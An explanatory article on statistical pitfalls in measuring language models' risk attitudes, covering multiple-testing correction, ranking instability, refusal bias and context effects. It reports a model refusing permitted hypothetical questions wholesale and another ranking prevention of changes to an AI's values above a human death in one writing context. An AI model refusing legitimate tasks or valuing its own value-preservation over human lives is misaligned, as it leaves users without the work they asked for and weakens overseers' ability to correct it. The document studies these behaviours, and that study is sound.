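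Mikaelson and colleagues faced the same problem when they told the models what the tokens would be used for. Depending on the prompt, the final number of tokens determined how many extra processors an AI system would receive, how strongly developers would steer its behaviour towards being helpful, or how much money a human would get. They compared each version with the original prompt for the same beneficiary, which gave 42 valid comparisons. If none of these uses had an effect and the tests were independent, testing at the 5% level would produce about two false positives on average, and at least one 88% of the time.

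They used *Holm's correction*, which limits the chance of any false alarm in a group of tests to 5%. Each test gives a p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if there is no real effect. The p-values are ordered from smallest to largest. With five tests, the smallest must be below 0.05 ÷ 5, the next below 0.05 ÷ 4, and so on. The procedure stops at the first p-value that isn't below its threshold.

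Suppose the five p-values are 0.001, 0.012, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.20. Their limits are 0.01, 0.0125, 0.0167, 0.025 and 0.05. The first two pass, but the third is above its limit, so it and the two after it fail. Without the correction, four of the five would count as significant.

Twenty of the 42 comparisons survived, far more than chance would produce. Eighteen shifted towards the sure amount and two towards the gamble. The 95% intervals include zero for both shifts towards the gamble and for one towards the sure amount. The other 17 are strong evidence of a general shift towards caution.

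Most of the shifts were small. Thirteen of the 20 were below half a token, and only two exceeded one token, both for Opus 5 when the tokens controlled steering. A user may not notice a shift of a quarter of a token.

Mikaelson and colleagues applied the correction separately to each model. This suits a claim about one model, such as "Kimi K3 responds to steering", but gives less protection to a claim about how many models respond. If nine groups of tests are independent and each has a 5% risk of a false alarm, the risk of at least one false alarm is up to 37%. Mikaelson and colleagues report that eight of the nine models responded to some consequence. One of the eight is Qwen3-8B, whose only shift that survived the correction was 0.10 token, with an interval that includes zero, so seven is a safer count.

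### Picking out the most extreme model

Chance also tends to exaggerate the highest and lowest results in a group of models. If nine identical models are each run once, and runs have a standard deviation of 1.0 token, the most cautious-looking model will appear about 1.5 tokens below their shared true value on average. With 50 runs each, the exaggeration falls to about 0.2 token.

Kimi K3 and Opus 5 were both clearly more cautious for a human than six of the other seven models, with GLM-5.2 close behind. Kimi K3 had the lowest certainty equivalent for a human, 7.76 tokens, but the data don't establish that it was the most cautious of the nine, because its difference from Opus 5 was only 0.22 token, with a standard error of about 0.21.

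A researcher who wants to single out one model can retest it and the models that scored closest to it, then estimate the difference from the new runs alone. Errors in the new runs didn't influence the choice of model, so they don't exaggerate its lead.

### When one model drops out of the ranking

Sun and colleagues ranked six models by how cautiously they acted at a given level of perceived risk when flying a drone, triaging patients and investing money. For five of the models, the order was the same in all three tasks (Kendall's W = 1.00).

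That result leaves out Grok 4, which was the most aggressive of the six models in the drone task and the most cautious in the other two. With Grok 4 included, W falls to 0.62, and the drone ranking's correlation with each of the other two falls to 0.33. The triage and investment rankings still agree perfectly.

The exclusion of one model doesn't explain why the three rankings agree so closely. Dropping the model the rankings disagree on most will usually make them look more consistent, which is a reason to be wary when a model is dropped after the results are known. But if all three rankings were random, the chance that dropping one of the six models would leave the other five in the same order in all three is at most about one in 2,400.

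The exclusion matters more for what a reader can conclude about a new model. Sun and colleagues suggest that an operator who measures a model's risk attitude in one task can use it to predict the model's behaviour in others. That worked for five models but failed completely for Grok 4. An operator who had tested it only on investments would have expected a cautious pilot, but it was the most aggressive of the six. The operator could not have foreseen this from the investment ranking, and six models are too few to estimate how often it happens.

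Rankings also don't show how large the differences between models are. Sun and colleagues found that the six models fell within a narrow part of the range covered by 100 people who did the same tasks. A narrow range means less variance between models, which lowers the reliability ratio for the same amount of noise.

### When a model refuses to choose

Claude Opus 5.5 refused so many questions that Mikaelson and colleagues left it out of their main analysis. It refused every time it was asked to choose tokens for itself, even when the tokens had no stated use, and 69% of the time when it was asked to choose for a human. Opus 5 answered all 17,750 of its calls on the same prompts.

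In one task, the model chose between two sets of rules for how many decisions it could make without human review, one a gamble and the other a sure option. Opus 5.5 refused in 89% of calls when the prompt described the gamble first, but in only 1% when it described the sure option first. In their introduction, Mikaelson and colleagues treat the refusals as a more extreme form of risk aversion. The order effect counts against this, because refusals caused by risk aversion should occur in either order. They later suggest that the refusals are reactions to the wording, but they couldn't investigate further because the safety filter's output didn't include reasons.

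Dropping refusals can bias an estimate. Suppose a model would choose the gamble in 50 of 100 trials and the sure amount in the other 50. If it refuses in 60% of the trials where it would have gambled and in 20% of the others, 20 gambles and 40 sure choices remain. The model then appears to choose the sure amount 67% of the time instead of 50%. If the same refusal rates apply on every rung and the width of the switch is 1 token, the fitted certainty equivalent falls by about 0.7 token. More trials would make the estimate more precise but would not remove the bias.

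Swapping the order of the options also fails to cancel any position bias if a model refuses more often in one order than in the other. With 50 calls in each order and the refusal rates from the autonomy task, about 90% of the remaining answers would come from prompts with the sure option first. A researcher could weight the two orders equally, but the gamble-first average would rest on five or six answers.

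One way to report such data is to give the widest range the refusals allow. If a model refuses 45 of 100 questions and chooses the sure amount in 35 of the other 55, its share of sure choices across all 100 could have been from 35% to 80%. Even this range assumes that the model would have made a choice if it had not refused. For someone deciding whether to use the model, the refusal rate may be more useful than a guess about the missing answers.

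### More trials cannot widen a test

Repeating a question removes error only for the conditions that a researcher repeats. A precise result from one wording or context can still be far from the average over all wordings or contexts.

Mikaelson and colleagues measured how Opus 5 chose in gambles described only by numbers, then compared this baseline with its choices in 21 other tests. In the eight token tests, including those with a human beneficiary, its choices differed from the baseline by at most 4% of the ladder's length. In nine of the 13 realistic scenarios, it was more cautious than its baseline. The largest shift, in the task about autonomy from human review, was 44% of the ladder's length. Repeating the token gambles, however many times, would not have revealed these shifts.

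Context also affects choices that don't involve gambles. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) asked five models to choose between two options, either in a neutral prompt or as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. In one experiment, the models compared 15 countries on questions such as which has the more interesting culture. Each model saw every pair 20 times in both orders for each question and context.

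For Llama-3.3-70B, 37% of the comparisons between contexts showed a significant difference at the 5% level, compared with 10% for paraphrases and 5% for changes in temperature. Chance alone would make about 5% of tests significant, so the differences between contexts are far too common to be chance. The evidence that paraphrases changed the preferences is weak (3 of 30 tests), and these results give no evidence that temperature did.

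In another experiment, the models compared 50 outcomes, such as saving animals, receiving money or avoiding shutdown. The overall order changed little, with an average correlation of 0.96 between contexts, but 60.8% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. For six of seven world regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI's values above preventing one death there when it was writing a school essay, but it didn't do so for any region in the neutral, news or Reddit contexts.

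Trhlik and colleagues also calculated exchange rates, such as how much money a model treats as equal to a human life. For the median pair of outcomes, the largest rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the smallest. Some of this gap would appear even if context had no effect, because these are the two most extreme of five estimates. If each rate had a random error of about 10%, the largest would typically exceed the smallest by about a quarter. Context therefore likely explains most, but not all, of the gap.

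These changes don't necessarily mean the models' values changed. A model writing a Reddit post may choose what suits the post, much as a speechwriter chooses what suits a client. Trhlik and colleagues leave this open. Either way, a user can't infer from a neutral prompt what the model will choose during a writing task, and the neutral prompt was often an outlier rather than an average of the contexts.

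### From stated choices to behaviour

A model's hypothetical choices between A and B may also fail to predict what it does when it can act. Mikaelson and colleagues warn that answers about lotteries are not guaranteed to predict behaviour in tasks where safety matters. They cite Slama and colleagues (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, and Gu and colleagues (2025) as evidence that models' stated preferences don't correlate strongly with what they do as agents.

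Trhlik and colleagues mention research that links models' pairwise preferences to the advice they give and the requests they refuse. That link could hold even if the preferences don't predict behavior in a long task, because advice and refusals are replies in a conversation and so resemble a stated choice more closely. An agent that manages a budget may never face a clear choice between a sure amount and a gamble with known odds, and its attitude to risk can affect its decisions only if it notices the risk.

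To find out whether stated choices predict actions, a researcher has to measure both, either for a group of models or for one model in many situations. Repeating the hypothetical question isn't enough. Noise in either measurement will weaken the observed correlation, whose expected value is the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. If each measurement has a reliability of 0.5, for example, a true correlation of 0.8 would appear as only 0.4. With enough repetitions, a researcher can therefore tell whether a weak correlation comes from noisy measurement or from a real difference between what models say and what they do.

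### Does a model have a risk attitude?

Some patterns persist across very different situations, which is the main reason to speak of a model's risk attitude. Sun and colleagues found the same order among five models in tasks as different as flying and triage. In the 21 tests by Mikaelson and colleagues, no model was clearly risk-averse in some and clearly risk-seeking in others. This is most informative for Opus 5 and Kimi K3, which were clearly risk-averse in most of the tests they completed properly. People's caution also varies between money and health, but we still find it useful to call some people cautious.

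A shift in models' scores doesn't always change how they compare with each other. In the country experiment, all five models moved towards richer countries in the neutral prompt and towards poorer ones in the video script. If context shifts every model's score in the same direction by a similar amount, their ranking can stay the same.

A model's measured level of risk aversion often depends more on the situation than on the model. Opus 5 was close to neutral when choosing tokens for itself and very cautious about its own autonomy. Grok 4 went from one end of the ranking to the other. Mainly for this reason, Mikaelson and colleagues conclude that a certainty equivalent from a choice ladder does not reliably describe a model's general risk attitude. They instead report the model's average across many tests, whether any test reverses the direction of its risk attitude, and how sharply it switches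 between options.

The disagreement is partly about how much the word "attitude" implies. The evidence supports calling Opus 5 more cautious than neutral across a varied set of tests, but not treating one number from one ladder as a fixed property of a model. It also gives little basis for predicting what an untested model will do in a new kind of task.

The table lists some common claims about a model and the evidence that each one needs.

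| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| It prefers A on this prompt | Repeated independent trials, with an interval for A's choice probability that lies entirely above 50% |
| It prefers A to B | The same result in both orders and in several wordings |
| Its certainty equivalent for this gamble is about 9.5 tokens | Repeated runs of a ladder, an interval that allows for the gap between rungs, and a count of refusals |
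| It is more cautious for a human than for itself | The same ladder for both, several wordings of each, and a correction if the researcher tested other beneficiaries too |
| It is risk-averse | Certainty equivalents below the risk-neutral point for many gambles and contexts, with all excluded tests reported |
| It will act cautiously as an agent | Observed actions in tasks like the intended use, or proof that stated choices predict such actions |
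| It is the most risk-averse of nine models | New runs of the leading model and its closest rivals, with a correction for the number of rivals |
| It is more risk-averse than model Y | Both models tested on the same varied gambles and contexts, an interval for the difference that excludes zero, and the same order in most contexts |
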